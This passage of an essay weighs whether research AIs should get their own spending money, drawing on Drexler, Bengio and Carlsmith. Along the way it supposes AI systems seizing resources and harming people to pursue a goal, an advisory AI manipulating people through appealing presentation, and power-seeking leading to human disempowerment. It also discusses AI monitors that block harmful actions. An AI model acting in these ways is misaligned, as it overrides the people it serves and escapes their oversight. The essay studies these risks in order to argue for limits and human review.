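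The calculation assumes that reviewing ten experiments takes no longer than reviewing one. This is reasonable if a proposal spends most of the two days waiting in someone's inbox. Batching reduces the waiting, but the scientist still has to read every proposal, and might read the tenth less carefully than the first.

A batch can also become out of date. The second experiment often depends on the result of the first, so approving a fixed list of ten could commit the laboratory to work it no longer needs. Approving a range of experiments, as in the Toronto chemistry campaign, avoids this. Scientists could also review the next batch while the current one is running, though they would have to decide without the latest results.

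Many laboratories have less to gain from faster approvals because their experiments, like Ginkgo's, are slow. If everything except approvals became only twice as fast, research would be 1.7 times as fast with an approval for each experiment, about 2.4 times with one approval for every ten experiments, and 2.5 times with no approvals. The argument from speed is strongest for research done entirely in software, where an extra experiment is also least likely to hurt anyone directly.

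### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions whether advanced research needs a single AI with a broad goal. He expects many AI systems to provide separate services, such as designing a molecule, analysing data or criticising a plan. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as an AI system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

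Drexler considers a familiar example in AI safety, a superintelligent system with the goal of curing cancer. Such a system might steal resources, build robotic laboratories everywhere or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that medical research already consists of many different tasks and that a collection of AI services could automate most of them, so no single system would need both the goal of curing cancer and the money to pursue it. People would keep strong oversight of resource investments, experiments on living subjects and clinical use.

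He answers the argument from speed by distinguishing three ways people can be involved. They can participate in each step, guide the work by setting objectives and assessing results, or monitor it and intervene if something looks dangerous. Only participation has to slow the work down. He also argues that an AI good enough to make excellent strategic decisions could instead offer people excellent options, and that people usually have time to choose among them.

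This is a strong case against giving an AI a reserve of its own. An expiring allowance is limited in both amount and time, and scientists can decide what it is for and monitor the spending without approving every reagent purchase. However, Drexler limits his claim about speed to basic research on AI technology. He expects applications that affect the world directly to need much more human involvement, and laboratory experiments often affect the world directly.

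Today's AI systems also differ from the specialised services that many readers thought his report described. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, which agrees with much of the report, argues that it neglected foundation models, general systems that developers adapt to many tasks. One such model can now plan an experiment, write the code and criticise the results. Its training no longer confines it to a narrow service, so the limits on what it does have to come from its permissions and budget.

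An advisory service may also steer the people it advises. Suppose one plan is worth 10 if people follow it, but only half would. Another is worth 7, and an appealing presentation would persuade 90% to follow it. An AI rewarded for results would recommend the second plan, because its expected value is 6.3, compared with 5 for the first. Drexler would instead reward the AI for the value of its advice assuming people accept it, which favours the first plan. This removes the incentive to manipulate people, although he expects competition may still favour systems that tell customers what they want to hear.

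### Bengio's Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes a research AI that isn't an agent. This "Scientist AI" has one part that generates theories to explain data and another that answers questions with probabilities. It is meant to have no goals in the world and no memory from one question to the next, so it would have no use for money of its own.

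The system would still help to choose experiments. Given the data so far, it would estimate how likely each theory was, then suggest experiments that were likely to reduce the uncertainty. People would run them and add the results to the data. A standard measure of how informative an experiment *e* is expected to be is

$$\text{Gain}(e)=H(T)-\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H(T\mid y,e)\big]$$

*H*(*T*) is the current uncertainty about which theory *T* is true, measured in bits, and the last term is the average uncertainty remaining after seeing the result *y*. If two theories are equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit. An experiment that always identifies the right theory gains 1 bit, while one that points to the right theory 90% of the time gains about 0.53.

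Suppose the perfect experiment costs $10,000 and the less reliable one costs $1,000. The cheaper experiment then yields more than five times as much information per dollar. A scientist can make that comparison and decide how much certainty the project needs. The AI has helped with one of the hardest parts of research planning without any authority over the budget.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a system that only answers questions can still affect the world, because people act on its answers. A prediction can make itself come true. They propose asking the AI what would happen if its answer had no influence, and using a second copy of the AI to judge whether releasing the answer could cause harm. They concede that asking for plans of action could bring back the risks that agents pose.

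That last concession is important for a research director because the experiment that tells scientists most today may not be the best start to a six-month program. Building a new instrument, for example, might teach them nothing for two months and a lot afterwards. Someone has to plan the sequence. People who do it themselves lose some of the benefit of a capable AI, but delegating it means asking the AI for a plan of action.

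The proposal is also a research plan for an unproven system, but one part of it could be useful sooner. Bengio and colleagues want a Scientist AI to estimate whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm, and to block the action if the risk is too high. They suggest adapting existing language models for this in the short term. A laboratory could use such a check on purchases an AI director makes from an allowance, although a fixed list would be more reliable for purchases the laboratory can specify in advance.

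### Carlsmith on incentives

Bounded services and non-agentic systems help only if people choose to use them. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) asks whether people would have strong incentives to build something more dangerous. He considers AI systems with three properties: they outperform the best people at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or hacking; they make and carry out plans; and they understand what they could gain from having more power. By his definition, even a system that can only answer questions may count as a planner.

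He suggests that people might do without such systems because many tasks don't seem to require this kind of planning, specialised systems may be enough, and the danger could put developers off. But planning and an understanding of the world are useful for many of the tasks people want done. Training a general planner may also be the most efficient way to get a system that does them, even if a safer design is possible.

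These incentives are one step in a longer argument. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out the later steps, in which some of the systems would have goals that conflict with human goals, some of those would seek power, and this could eventually leave humanity permanently disempowered. Strong incentives to build capable planners don't establish these later steps, each of which needs its own evidence.

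Competition gives companies a reason to let research AIs spend money on their own. A company whose AI can hire a contractor at midnight may get a patent before a competitor whose AI has to wait until Monday for approval. Investors may also want an agent that can earn money in any way it finds, with very little supervision. Once one company gives its AI this freedom and does well, others will find it harder to refuse their own AIs the same freedom.

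However, a company may have reason to build an AI that plans well without having reason to give it wealth that it can save and trade. It can use the best available planner and still let the planner's allowance expire every month. In the earlier calculation, batching approvals gave a 10-fold speed-up instead of a 12.5-fold one. That difference might matter in a close race, but the company would have to weigh it against its liability for losses if the AI spent a large reserve badly.

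Carlsmith also argues that AI systems that don't seek power can still cause a lot of harm, but that the harm is limited by the power they already have. This is a good reason to keep grants small and specific even when the AI seems trustworthy. If an AI with a monthly allowance of $15,000 makes a serious mistake, the university can lose that month's money and perhaps some equipment. If the AI had a reserve of several million dollars and contracts with outside laboratories, the same mistake could spread much further before anyone stopped it.

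The incentive to give an AI its own account will be strongest where human approval is needlessly slow. If a university takes three weeks to approve a $200 reagent, its scientists have good reason to ask for such an AI. Putting the reagent on a list of approved purchases would remove most of that incentive.
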